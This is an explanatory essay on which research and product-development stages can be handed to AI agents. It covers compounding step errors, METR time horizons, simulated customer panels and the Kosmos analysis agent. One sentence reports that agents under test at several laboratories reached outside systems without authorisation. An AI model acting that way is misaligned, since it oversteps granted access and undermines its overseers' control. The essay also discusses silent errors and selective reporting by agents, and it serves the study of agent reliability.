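# Delegating research and product development to AI agents: which stages are safe to hand over and which need a human check

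## Stages of development, checkpoints and the arithmetic of long pipelines

An AI agent is a language model that plans and carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as code, web search, simulators or laboratory robots. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent given a data set to analyse can write a script, run it, correct any errors and run it again. Kosmos, a system for scientific data analysis, can work like this for up to twelve hours. Companies and laboratories now use agents to search the literature, run simulations, write software, design parts, operate laboratory equipment and screen ideas for new products.

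Researchers and managers have always delegated work, but agents change how much time goes into producing it relative to checking it. *Research with AI Agents* (Lotz and Wenzel, 2026) gives the example of a literature search, where the researcher has 10 to 50 references after ten minutes but still has to read them. Lotz and Wenzel think that agents are already fast, that the quality of their work is not yet dependable, and that human checking is the bottleneck. A laboratory that approves every step loses most of the time the agent saved, but if it approves nothing, it learns of mistakes late, perhaps from its customers. So it matters which stages can continue without a person and which should wait for one.

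Here, *delegation* means letting an agent finish a stage of work without a person approving its steps. A *checkpoint* is a point where work stops until a named person has examined it and decided whether it should continue. A dashboard is not a checkpoint, nor is a report read after the parts have been ordered, because neither stops the work.

### The stages of a project

A laboratory that wants to know whether a new coating slows the ageing of batteries starts with that question and searches the literature for earlier attempts. It then chooses a method, deciding how many cells to test, at what temperature, and how much capacity a cell must lose before it counts as aged. In the execution stage, it runs the tests on the bench or in a simulation. Analysis turns the raw readings into a number with an error bar. In interpretation, the researchers decide whether the coating or something else, such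 as a warmer shelf, explains that number, and then they write the report. *Agentic AI in Research*, a page of guidance from Harvard's Kempner Institute, describes much the same sequence, with a loop from analysis back to the hypothesis and a researcher who reviews and steers between stages. It advises handing an agent a single stage for now and keeping fuller autonomy for well-defined, low-stakes work.

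Suppose the coating works and a company wants to sell an e-bike battery that uses it. Product development has different stages: the idea; a concept, which describes the product's range, weight and price concretely enough to show a buyer; a business case, which compares expected sales with costs; design; testing; and launch. Many companies have long had checkpoints between these stages, where they decide whether to continue or stop.

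The harm an error does depends on the stage of development. A badly chosen question makes later work worthless, however well it is done, but the question is easy to change on the first day. A wrong tolerance in a rough sketch takes an afternoon to fix, while the same error in a part already in production may lead to a recall. In *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation*, Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues (2025) treat the severity of the risk as dependent on the product, its use, how close the design stage is to production, how autonomous the system is, and whether a human validates the result. No single error rate for "AI in product development" could settle what to delegate, because the same rate would matter more for an aeroplane than for a pen.

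### Checks, silent errors and logs

An *automatic check* is a test that a program can run to tell a right result from a wrong one. Software has many such checks. A compiler rejects malformed code, and a test suite runs the program on inputs whose correct output is known. Lotz and Wenzel see the largest efficiency gains where such checks exist. The human's job then shifts from reading code to deciding what counts as a right result, which includes judging whether a test the agent wrote for itself tests the right thing.

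Their example from pathology shows that what a check catches depends on its criterion. SPARK, a system from Cologne, lets a language model propose measurable features of tissue and write the code that computes them. It runs each piece of code on ten small image tiles to see whether it executes and how long it takes. If the code fails, a second agent receives the error message and can revise the code up to three times. This test stops code that crashes or runs too slowly, but it would pass code that runs quickly and measures the wrong thing.

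That is a *silent error*, a wrong result with no crash, warning or other visible sign. The Kempner Institute's page describes a common kind, in which code scores well because test data leaked into training, while the accompanying text describes a properly run experiment. A silent error is worse than a crash because it doesn't stop the pipeline, and the wrong result passes to the next stage as if it were valid data.

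Finding an error afterwards requires the *execution log*, the full record of what an agent tried, ran and discarded. The Kempner Institute asks researchers to keep prompts, code, data versions, random seeds and tool outputs. The log also lets a reader detect *selective reporting*, which means running several analyses and reporting only the one that came out best without saying so. The final report alone would not reveal this. However, Lotz and Wenzel point out that a complex agent's recorded reasoning and tool calls are too long for human review, and that a model's own explanation does not reliably show how it reached an output. In practice, people sample the log, search it, or trace one suspicious number back through it.

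### How small error rates compound

Let an agent go wrong at any one step with probability *e*. It gets the first step right with probability 1 − *e*. If the steps are independent, it gets the first two right with probability (1 − *e*) × (1 − *e*), and all *n* of them with probability

(1 − *e*)^*n*

*Compounding* is the fall in the chance of a correct final result as a process adds steps that can each fail. Even an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance (0.99^100) of completing 100 steps without an error.

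| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | practically nil |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If a check catches and repairs a share *c* of the errors as they happen, the effective error rate per step falls to *e*(1 − *c*). With *e* at 1% and *c* at 90%, that rate is 0.1%, and the chance of a clean run over the same 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%, even though the agent is no better than before. For small *e*, the chance of a clean run depends on the expected number of uncaught errors, which is the number of steps multiplied by the effective error rate. If that number is one, a little more than a third of runs are clean; for nine in ten to be clean, it has to be about 0.1.

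By the same arithmetic, tests of single steps can understate progress on long tasks. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% per step barely changes the score on such a test, but the agent can then chain about 690 steps, rather than 69, before its chance of success falls to 50%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) makes this its central point.

This arithmetic gives a useful first estimate but not a reliable forecast. Its weakest part is the assumption of independence. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, runs an agent several times on each of its test tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.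 *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs across METR's data, the agent either always succeeded or always failed, whereas independence would give about 60%. Whether an agent fails seems to depend largely on the task and only partly on luck.

When an agent's errors cluster in certain projects, more projects finish without errors for the same average error rate, but reruns and checks help less. Suppose an agent makes no errors on half of a company's projects and errs at 2% of steps on the other half. The average is still 1%, but 57% of hundred-step projects are error-free, compared with 37% if the errors were spread evenly. Rerunning a failed project, or taking a vote among five runs, does little good where the agent fails every time, and five runs that agree may share one mistake. Two checks that each catch 90% of errors catch 99% together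 only if their misses are independent, and both are likely to miss a silent error.

Agents also correct some of their own mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced METR's method, compares transcripts of 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 agent with 32 by a newer one. Older agents tended to repeat the failed action. Newer agents were markedly better at adapting after a mistake, but still struggled in environments without clear feedback. Self-correction lowers an agent's effective error rate just as an outside check does, but it helps least with silent errors because the agent needs a sign that something went wrong.

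Finally, many errors don't affect the result, such as a clumsy axis label or a redundant search. If only three in ten do, a 1% error rate is effectively 0.3%, and the hundred-step run succeeds 74% of the time with no checks. The formula also applies only when every step has to succeed. When an agent screens a thousand candidate ideas in parallel, a mistake about one loses only that idea.

### What measured time horizons add

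The steps in a real task are hard to count, so METR measures a task by how long it takes a skilled human. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR pays experts to do its tasks, which are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as a task's length (for some tasks it uses estimates). It then runs the agent on the tasks, fits a curve of success against length, and finds where the curve crosses 50% or 80%. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the agent works, and an agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than the expert did.

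If the compounding formula held with human minutes in place of steps, the 80% horizon would be a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon. Ord (2025) derives this fraction in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* If an agent fails at a constant rate per human-minute, doubling the length of a task squares the agent's chance of success. The chance of finishing a task of length *t* is then (1/2)^(*t*/*T*₅₀), where *T*₅₀ is the 50% horizon, or the agent's half-life. Setting this to 0.8 gives *t* = *T*₅₀ × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, so the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon.

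Measured ratios are lower. Ord considered the ratio of 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet close enough, given the noise. The two figures for GPT-5 are METR's, which tdo (2025) copied into *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, when they appeared. The other rows give METR's values for two later Anthropic models; those for Claude Opus 4.5 come from the original set of tasks.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
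|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate (theory) | – | – | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | at most 0.19 |

The 80% column is more useful for deciding what to delegate, though failing one task in five is still a lot. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of success on a task of 4 h 49 min. For an 80% chance, the task had to be under half an hour, whereas the constant failure rate would have allowed an hour and a half. The exact ratio is very uncertain, but the difference goes in the same direction in every row. Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* gives METR's 95% interval for the 4 h 49 min estimate as 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min.

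One possible explanation is simply that the tasks are a mixture of easy and hard ones. Suppose that an agent fails at a constant rate during any task, with a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and 50 hours on the other half. Its overall success rate is then 80% on tasks that take 22 minutes and 50% on tasks that take about two and a half hours, a ratio of 0.15, because the hard tasks lower the success rate at short lengths and the easy ones keep it up at long lengths. This fits METR's remark about tasks that GPT-5 always or never solves. It also means that a lower average failure rate gives no reassurance to a user who cannot tell which kind of task they are delegating.

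It is much harder to establish whether the risk of failure at each step grows or shrinks as an agent works through a task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested this directly in 2025. They gave models the plan and the knowledge for an artificial task, so that only execution was left, and scored each step. Accuracy fell as the run went on, and a model was more likely to err when its context contained its own earlier errors. Larger models showed the same effect, but models that reason at length before answering did not. The models tested are now old. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports that the risk of failure accelerates, with collapse in as few as 16 self-directed steps. Its projections call for caution because its "reliability" is not the 1 − *e* of the compounding formula: it projects 42% success over eight steps from a mean reliability of 61% per step, whereas eight independent steps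 at 61% would give 2%.

In February 2026 Ord withdrew his assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a curve that allows the rate to change during a task, and found that it fell for every model. In November Zhao showed that such a fit does not establish a falling rate, because a mixture of tasks with constant or even rising rates can produce the same curve. Zhao then analysed repeated runs of the same task and found no evidence of a falling rate. For the five strongest models in METR's original data, the runs suggest a rising one. That result rests on assumptions that the data cannot verify, and in METR's newer data it depends on how METR obtained the human times. So nobody can yet tell from such a curve whether a single checkpoint belongs early or late in a run.

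The dispute matters most for people who need high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 4 h 49 min, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while the falling rate that Hamilton fitted implies about 15 seconds. Ord calls these horizons "deeply uncertain", and METR does not publish them because it would need many more tasks, including very short ones.

Long time horizons are hard to measure because there are too few long tasks. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks it used for Claude Mythos Preview, which is why the table has only a lower bound. METR (2026) had timed human experts on just 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the growth rate held up despite uncertainty in the human times,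 but that a systematic error in those times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. On 20 November 2026, METR published a new set with longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the time horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human work week, doubling every 3.6 months.

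A work week is a long horizon, and planning around the half-hour horizons of 2025 would be a mistake, but the figure applies to a particular kind of work. The tasks behind the earlier horizons are self-contained and designed to be checked automatically. METR itself lists ways they differ from real work, including that a program scores every task and that very few tasks punish a mistake, and Witkin uses this list to criticize METR in *Against the METR graph*. In follow-up work, METR found that results drop substantially when people judge the whole product instead of a program scoring it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI to argue that horizons on real work are far shorter and, at 80% success, have grown much more slowly than METR's trend would suggest. Naam is arguing a case, and the companies' internal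 figures don't come from controlled tests, but the gap is in the direction we would expect from METR's own caveats.

### Four questions for every case

An error rate by itself therefore cannot settle whether to delegate a stage. Four further facts about the stage do much of the work.

1. **Can a program check the result?** Where it can, an agent may fail often and cheaply, because the check rejects the failures and the agent tries again. Somebody still has to make sure that the check tests what the project needs.

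2. **Would an error show?** A bridge model that collapses in simulation shows its error. A regression on the wrong column does not. If errors stay silent, the number of steps between checkpoints matters far more, since every later step builds on the bad one.

3. **Can the step be undone?** A team can restore yesterday's code in a minute, but it cannot recover a sample that a robot has used up or a product that customers have already bought. The same question covers what an agent can touch: in a year of what The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* calls "multiple high-profile hacking incidents", several laboratories reported that agents under test had reached outside systems without authorisation, so an agent's access matters as well as its accuracy.

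4. **Who decides what counts as success?** For a sorting routine the answer is in the specification. For a research question or a product idea it is a judgement, and here the newest agents are still weak. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff did not find one of them useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays from MIT Technology Review. Göpfert and colleagues describe the engineering version of the problem: some requirements seem so obvious to people that nobody writes them down, and a design can meet every stated objective and miss those.

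## Choosing a product idea with simulated customers

Whether people will want a new product is also a judgement. No program can check it, and a bad choice may become clear only when the product fails to sell, so companies rarely decide all at once. In the widely used Stage-Gate process, managers decide at a gate before each stage whether to pay for it or kill the project. Robert Cooper, who created the process, compares it in *Stage-Gate Agentic* (2025) to five-card stud poker, where players bet more as more cards turn up. A market study costs little and helps a company decide whether to build a prototype, and tests of the prototype help it decide whether to pay for production. Each gate is a checkpoint in the sense used here.

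### Stage-Gate with agents

Cooper thinks agents undermine this logic by making the information so cheap. Calling managers together to approve the next step may soon cost more than letting an agent carry it out, and one manager likened such a meeting to "convening an executive meeting to approve a Google search". Cooper therefore cuts the process to three stages: building the business case, developing and validating the product, and launching it.

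Agents do most of the work on the business case. They look for gaps in the market, propose concepts, study competitors, assess technical feasibility, check regulations and patents, try out virtual prototypes, and forecast revenue and profit. To learn what customers want, they analyse the sentiment in customers' writing or question "synthetic personas". Another agent then combines the results. Cooper expects this work to take hours or days instead of weeks. He expects agents to save the most time in the first half of the process, through the first physical prototypes, and less in field trials, production and launch.

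People still decide at all three gates. At the first, managers judge whether a vague idea fits the company's strategy, using background research and an early score from agents. At the second, which commits the company to development, an agent may recommend go or kill, but managers weigh the risk and the other projects competing for money. At the third, they decide whether and when to launch. But Cooper expects continuous assessment by AI to largely replace periodic gate meetings in the longer term, which is hard to reconcile with his insistence on human oversight.

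All this is a forecast, and Cooper co-founded a company named after the process. He notes that his industry examples, such as a 22% cut in development time at Procter & Gamble, come from AI tools rather than agents.

Of the tasks he gives to agents, questioning synthetic personas is probably the most tempting, because real surveys are slow and expensive. It is also among the hardest to check. Someone can repeat a patent search or recalculate a profit forecast, but checking a simulated customer's answers requires real customers. Companies already sell this service. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) names five, including Simile and Aaru.

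### From a persona to a purchase-intent score

A simulated customer is a language model prompted to answer a survey or interview as a given kind of buyer would. The most encouraging evidence for testing product ideas this way comes from *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025), written by staff of PyMC Labs and the consumer-goods company Colgate-Palmolive. The study used 57 past surveys in which 9,300 Americans had rated ideas for personal care products, one idea per survey.

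They based each persona on a real participant. They prompted the model to take part in a product survey as a person of that participant's age, gender and location and, where the survey had recorded them, income and ethnicity. They then showed the model the same slide the participant had seen, which described the product and often included a picture, and the model answered the question "How likely are you to purchase the product?" in a short text.

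To turn an answer such as "I'd probably try it, but I'd wait for an offer" into a score from 1 to 5, Maier and colleagues wrote an anchor statement for each score, from an unlikely purchase to a likely one. An embedding model converts the answer and the anchors into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity. The method subtracts the lowest of the five similarities from all five, then scales the results so that they add up to 100%.

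| Score | Similarity to the anchor | Minus the lowest | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 9% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 22% |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 39% |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 30% |

The average score, weighted by these probabilities, is 3.9. Without the subtraction, the probabilities would all lie between 15% and 24%, and almost every answer would score near the middle. Maier and colleagues repeat the calculation with six sets of anchors and average the results.

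The models need to answer in text first because they give poor numbers when asked for them directly. They nearly always chose 3, while most real participants chose 4 or 5.

### Ranking 57 product ideas

With the text method, the spread of simulated answers was much closer to the real one. On a scale where 1 means identical distributions, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.88 with this method and 0.26 when it had to give a number. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.80 with the text method.

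A company choosing between ideas cares more about how they rank. Ranking them is hard even with real people, because nearly all the products averaged close to 4.0. To estimate how well one human panel predicts another, Maier and colleagues split each survey's participants in half at random, correlated the two halves' average scores across the 57 products, and repeated this 2,000 times. With both models, the correlation between simulated and human averages was 90% of the correlation between the two halves. The correlation with the human averages was 0.72, so the simulation accounted for about half of the variation between products. That is a good result for a method that needs no new survey, but "90%" makes it sound better than it is, because half a human panel is a noisy predictor. A simulation with little random noise of its own could in principle beat it.

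When Maier and colleagues left the demographic details out of Gemini's prompts, the distribution of answers became even more realistic, at 0.91, but the ranking score fell from 92% to 50%. Realistic answers are therefore not evidence of a good ranking. They also trained a conventional statistical model on half of the surveys, using the participants' demographics and broad product features such as price tier. It scored 65% on the other half, compared with 88% for the simulation, which suggests that the language model gets useful information from the product description itself.

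The main weakness of the test is that Maier and colleagues tuned the anchors by hand on the same 57 surveys they used to test them, so they don't know how well the anchors would work on other surveys. The simulated panels also did not consistently reproduce differences by gender and region. And the test compared the panels' answers with what people said they would buy, which can differ from what they buy.

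In *Leaving Insight to Digital Twins?*, Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues (2026) tested the text method on other data. They surveyed 461 Americans about eight soft-drink brands and gave GPT-4o each respondent's demographic profile. The method again produced more realistic variation than direct ratings, but the simulated customers still varied less than the real respondents and liked the brands more. The study replicates only part of the earlier work because it covered existing brands and did not rank dozens of new ideas.

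Simulated customers also give reasons for their answers. Maier and colleagues consider this a further advantage because real participants often write little more than "It's good". Pandey and Jajoo, two researchers at the company Kairosity, compared simulated reasons with those of 94 Indian women who rated three sunscreen concepts (*Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, 2026). The simulated reasons often echoed the selling points on the concept slides. For example, a simulation might count natural ingredients as a reason to buy, whereas one woman doubted that plant-based ingredients would protect her.

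Pandey and Jajoo used the reasons to predict purchase intent on the five-point scale in 30 difficult cases. The average error was 1.3 points with the women's own reasons, 1.8 with no reasons, and 2.3 with simulated reasons. The sample is small and covers one product category, but a team that redesigned its sunscreen around the simulated reasons could easily fix the wrong thing.

### Predicting particular people

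A *digital twin* is a more ambitious simulation that represents one real person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested twins in 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from luxury goods to privacy and hiring. They built the twins from the data set published in *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), for which people spent almost two and a half hours on average answering more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. Each twin's prompt contained all of that person's answers. The same people then took part in the new studies, and Peng and colleagues compared each person's answers with those of their twin.

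Across people, the average correlation between human and twin was 0.20, which Peng and colleagues liken to the correlation between height and intelligence. They also measured accuracy, defined as one minus the average error divided by the length of the scale. The full twins scored 0.748, personas with only 14 demographic facts 0.746, a model with no personal information 0.734, and random answers 0.629. The long questionnaire therefore added almost nothing to accuracy, but it did help in ordering people, raising the correlation from 0.15 with demographics alone to 0.20.

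Toubia and colleagues had earlier reported more favourable figures for twins from the same data. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites their accuracy as 71.7%, about 88% of the accuracy people achieve when reproducing their own earlier answers. The two results are compatible because the earlier work did not compare the twins with demographic personas, and so could not show how little the extra detail contributed.

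Newer models did little better. Peng and colleagues tried several, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the highest correlation in any configuration was 0.23. Part of the difficulty is that people's answers are hard to predict. Even a conventional model trained on 650 real answers to the same question had a correlation below 0.29.

The twins also erred in consistent directions. They varied less than real people on 154 of the 164 outcomes, relied on demographic stereotypes, and matched educated, wealthier and politically moderate people better than others. They also knew more and reasoned better than their human counterparts, and viewed technology more favorably. For instance, they were more willing to accept hiring by algorithm. That last bias is a particular concern for a company testing an idea for an AI product.

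### Why both results can hold

Maier and colleagues asked which products people like more on average, while Peng and colleagues asked how particular people would answer. Predicting the average is much easier. Suppose 200 people rate two toothpastes. The average ratings are 4.1 and 3.9, and individual ratings typically differ from the average by about a point. A simulation in which every persona gives 4.1 to one toothpaste and 3.9 to the other would rank them correctly but wouldn't show who prefers which.

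Actual simulations behave somewhat like this. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 simulated respondents from participants in a European survey of social attitudes. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the simulated answers had a correlation of 0.59 with the typical answer for a person's profile, compared with 0.44 for real people's answers. Their correlation with the person's actual answer was only 0.28. Repeated runs of the same persona produced only 12% of the variation among real people that their profiles don't explain.

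Simulations may not be safe for comparing groups of buyers. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found that models make demographic groups look far more different than they are. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in a model's answers. In a task where a team had to pick which group to target, relying on the models would have led to the wrong choice in 50% to 72% of cases. These questions were about attitudes, so the error rate may differ for consumer products, but the result is a reason to distrust simulations used to identify the ideal buyer.

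Averaging is also limited because it removes only the errors that differ from persona to persona, not those that all personas share. In the mega-study, the twins' average answer missed the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues equate to the precision of a sample of ten people. Asking ten thousand twins would not close that gap. A shared error doesn't change the products' ranking if it raises every score equally, but it can if it affects one product more than the others, which is the risk with unfamiliar products.

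Maier and colleagues think their method worked for oral care products because the training data contained many discussions and reviews of them. They warn that the method "will not conjure valid consumer preferences" where such material is scarce. The twins in the mega-study may have the same limitation. They showed a strong default effect, the tendency to keep a preselected option, in a famous experiment that their training data probably described, but not in a new one.

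*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) collects further cases from the literature. In one, a simulated poll came within about 4 percentage points of the real result on a frequently polled question, but missed by 10 to 18 points on new questions about immigration. In another, GPT-3.5 overstated what people would pay for a projector built into a laptop by a factor of about three. GPT-4o came close to the human figure, so simulations can sometimes be accurate about novel products, and newer models may do better. Direct evidence on new products is still limited, and *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* notes that little is known about how digital twins respond to new advertisements and product claims.

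### Ten concepts, one of them unfamiliar

Suppose a company has ten ideas for dental products. Nine are variations on toothpaste, and the tenth, J, is a lozenge that replaces brushing. The table shows the share of customers a simulation predicts would buy each product and the share who really would. Launching a product costs $2 million, and each percentage point of customers who buy it brings in $100,000, so 20% of customers must buy it for the company to break even.

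| Concept | Simulated buyers | Real buyers |
|---|---|---|
| J (lozenge) | 36% | 18% |
| A | 31% | 30% |
| B | 28% | 27% |
| C | 24% | 24% |
| D | 22% | 21% |
| E | 17% | 16% |
| F | 13% | 14% |
| G | 12% | 12% |
| H | 9% | 10% |
| I | 8% | 8% |

The simulation ranks the nine toothpastes in the right order and is never more than one point off. Across all ten products, its correlation with reality is 0.81, higher than the 0.72 in the study of 57 surveys. But it ranks the lozenge first when it should be fifth. If the company launches the lozenge because of the simulation, it loses $200,000 instead of making the $1.6 million it expected, whereas toothpaste A would have made $1 million.

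Now suppose the company uses the simulation only to choose three ideas, J, A and B, to test in surveys of real customers. With 300 people per product, the surveys would typically put the lozenge at 18%, give or take 4 points, and A at 30%, give or take 5. The company picks A and has paid for three surveys instead of ten.

Screening is less safe when the simulation underestimates demand. If the two columns were swapped, 36% of real customers would want the lozenge but the simulation would report 18%. The correlation would still be 0.81, but the lozenge, the best of the ten ideas, would come fifth in the simulation, and the company would drop it without asking a single customer. No later gate could catch the error, because the project would never reach one. A company can guard against this by testing every unfamiliar idea with real people, whatever its simulated score, along with a few rejected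 ideas chosen at random.

### What simulated customers can decide

Many proponents of simulated customers recommend them only for narrowing the options. Maier and colleagues propose that companies screen ideas this way and keep human panels for the most promising ones, which would also give small firms access to research they cannot afford now. *TwinStore* (2026) describes a simulated shop with synthetic shoppers, intended to narrow the options before a test with real customers. This seems a fair use, because a company with a hundred ideas will not survey people about all of them. Without a simulated ranking, it would often rely on a manager's hunch.

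Proponents also reply that the simulations will improve with better data. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that firms can use the customer records they already hold to build twins about as accurate as the published ones. That makes twins cheaper but not good enough, because the published ones predict individuals poorly. Maier and colleagues argue more convincingly that many earlier failures came from asking models for numbers. Kaiser and colleagues' test partly supports this, since the text method helped there too, but the simulated customers were still too enthusiastic.

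The evidence does not support basing an investment on the simulated figures. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) recommends simulated answers for gathering ideas and piloting research, but not for claims about what percentage of consumers hold a view. The 36% figure for the lozenge is a claim of this kind, and a revenue forecast has to rely on one.

This matters for Cooper's version of Stage-Gate, in which the synthetic personas contribute to the business case for the second gate. Managers rightly make the decision there, and Cooper expects them to challenge what the agents have produced. But a simulated 36% looks the same as a surveyed 36% in a spreadsheet, so managers need to know which figures came from people. *AI Risks in Product Development* (2025), a practitioner's warning published by Scrum.org, describes teams that accept a model's hypothesis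 about customers without running the experiment, after which nobody takes responsibility for the outcome.

Statistical checks on the simulation cannot replace real customers. Tigre and Souto's checks test, for example, whether the simulated panel resembles the company's customers and whether different models agree. A bad result is a reason to abandon the panel, but a good one does not establish that the panel is right. To establish that, Tigre and Souto require real answers to the same question, kept aside for comparison, so someone has to ask customers before the company commits money to development.

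## A twelve-hour data analysis by Kosmos

Data analysis looks easier to delegate than market research, because a second person can repeat a calculation and compare the answers. Edison Scientific, a commercial spinout of the research organisation FutureHouse, released Kosmos in November 2025 at $200 a run. Each run involves a great deal of analysis.

### What happens during a run

A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a goal, such as explaining why cooling protects a mouse's brain from injury. Kosmos then works in cycles of up to ten parallel tasks. Data-analysis agents write and run code in Jupyter notebooks, documents that keep code and its output together, while literature agents search for and read papers. Kosmos adds summaries of the results to a shared structured record, called a "world model" (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, *Kosmos*, 2025), and uses it to propose the next cycle's tasks.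 When it judges the goal complete, it writes three or four reports in which every statement cites a notebook or a paper.

The record makes long runs possible, since a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. An average run executes about 42,000 lines of code in 166 data analyses and reads 1,500 papers in 36 literature searches. Much of this work happens in parallel, so the compounding formula applies to the few analyses that support each conclusion, not to all 42,000 lines.

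In the 2025 version of Kosmos, the scientist could not step in between cycles. The whole run was one delegated stage that people could check only before it started and after it ended, and both checks take work. Kosmos did best with data that people had already cleaned, labelled and normalised. In three of the seven projects that Mitchener and colleagues describe, preliminary runs gave different results depending on how people had prepared the data. For a project on solar cells, the prompt included a warning that Kosmos had previously miscalculated one measure of cell quality, and an instruction to trust the researchers' table if the numbers disagreed.

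### How experts judged 102 statements

To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative and asked expert scientists to judge each one without seeing the code or citations behind it. The experts tested data statements by analyzing the same dataset themselves, and literature statements by doing their own search. They judged whether interpretations, which combine results into a claim about what the results mean, followed from the report.

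| Type of statement | Supported | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74–92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64–92% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36–77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71–86% |

The paper gives only the percentages. The counts are the smallest whole numbers that produce each percentage, and they already add up to the total of 102, so no other combination fits. The intervals are calculated as if the statements were independent, but all of them came from three reports, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

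Interpretation was 28 percentage points less reliable than data analysis. With only 19 interpretations in the sample, the real gap could be anywhere from about 5 to 50 points, so it is much more certain that the gap exists than how large it is.

The marking was somewhat generous. Experts could accept a data statement even if the numbers didn't match exactly. If an unclear statement left an expert unsure, the team clarified it and asked again. Experts also had to assume that the results behind an interpretation were correct, so 57.9% is how often Kosmos drew reasonable inferences from those results. The rate of true conclusions would be lower. The study has no human baseline, because nobody put statements from ordinary papers through the same test, and some of those would surely have failed too.

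Consider a conclusion that rests on two data statements and one interpretation. If errors are independent, all three hold with probability

0.855 × 0.855 × 0.579 = 0.42

Uncertainty about interpretation alone gives the 42% estimate a range of 27% to 56%. If both data statements come from one notebook and are either both right or both wrong, the estimate rises to 49%. Improving interpretation, the least reliable step, would help most. Perfect interpretation would raise the estimate from 42% to 73%, while perfect data analysis would raise it only to 58%.

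### Traceable errors are not rare errors

Edison stresses that a reader can trace every conclusion to lines of code or passages in a paper. This is an advantage over a chatbot's unsupported answer, but a citation only shows where to look. In one rejected statement, Kosmos reported a very strong negative correlation between carnosine, a small molecule in the brain, and the make-up of certain fats. An expert found the error only by repeating the analysis. Kosmos had somehow mixed up the values for some of the mice, and the true correlation was weak and not significant. A link to the notebook would have led a reader to the mistake, but the notebook would also have appeared to support the statement.

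A discovery in a Kosmos report contains about 25 claims based on eight or nine agent runs. At Kosmos's average accuracy, about five of those claims are wrong, and the report doesn't indicate which ones. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that no automatic method can reliably determine whether a claim is accurate, novel and significant.

Recalculating a result on the same data can confirm the number but can't show whether it arose by chance. Suppose a dataset contains only noise and each of the 166 analyses runs one test at the usual 5% threshold. About eight will look significant. An expert who repeats one of those eight will get the same number and mark it as supported. To see the problem, the expert would need fresh data or the execution log, which also records the roughly 158 analyses that found nothing significant.

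### Cooled mice and a question the data cannot answer

Kosmos's analysis of brain cooling shows how much calculation and interpretation can differ in quality. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis activated a group of temperature-regulating neurons in mice. Six of the mice were free to cool, five stayed warm in a heated enclosure, and six served as controls. Activating the neurons protected the brain only when the mice cooled. The researchers measured hundreds of small molecules in brains taken 30 minutes after the activation, and Kosmos received these measurements before the study was public.

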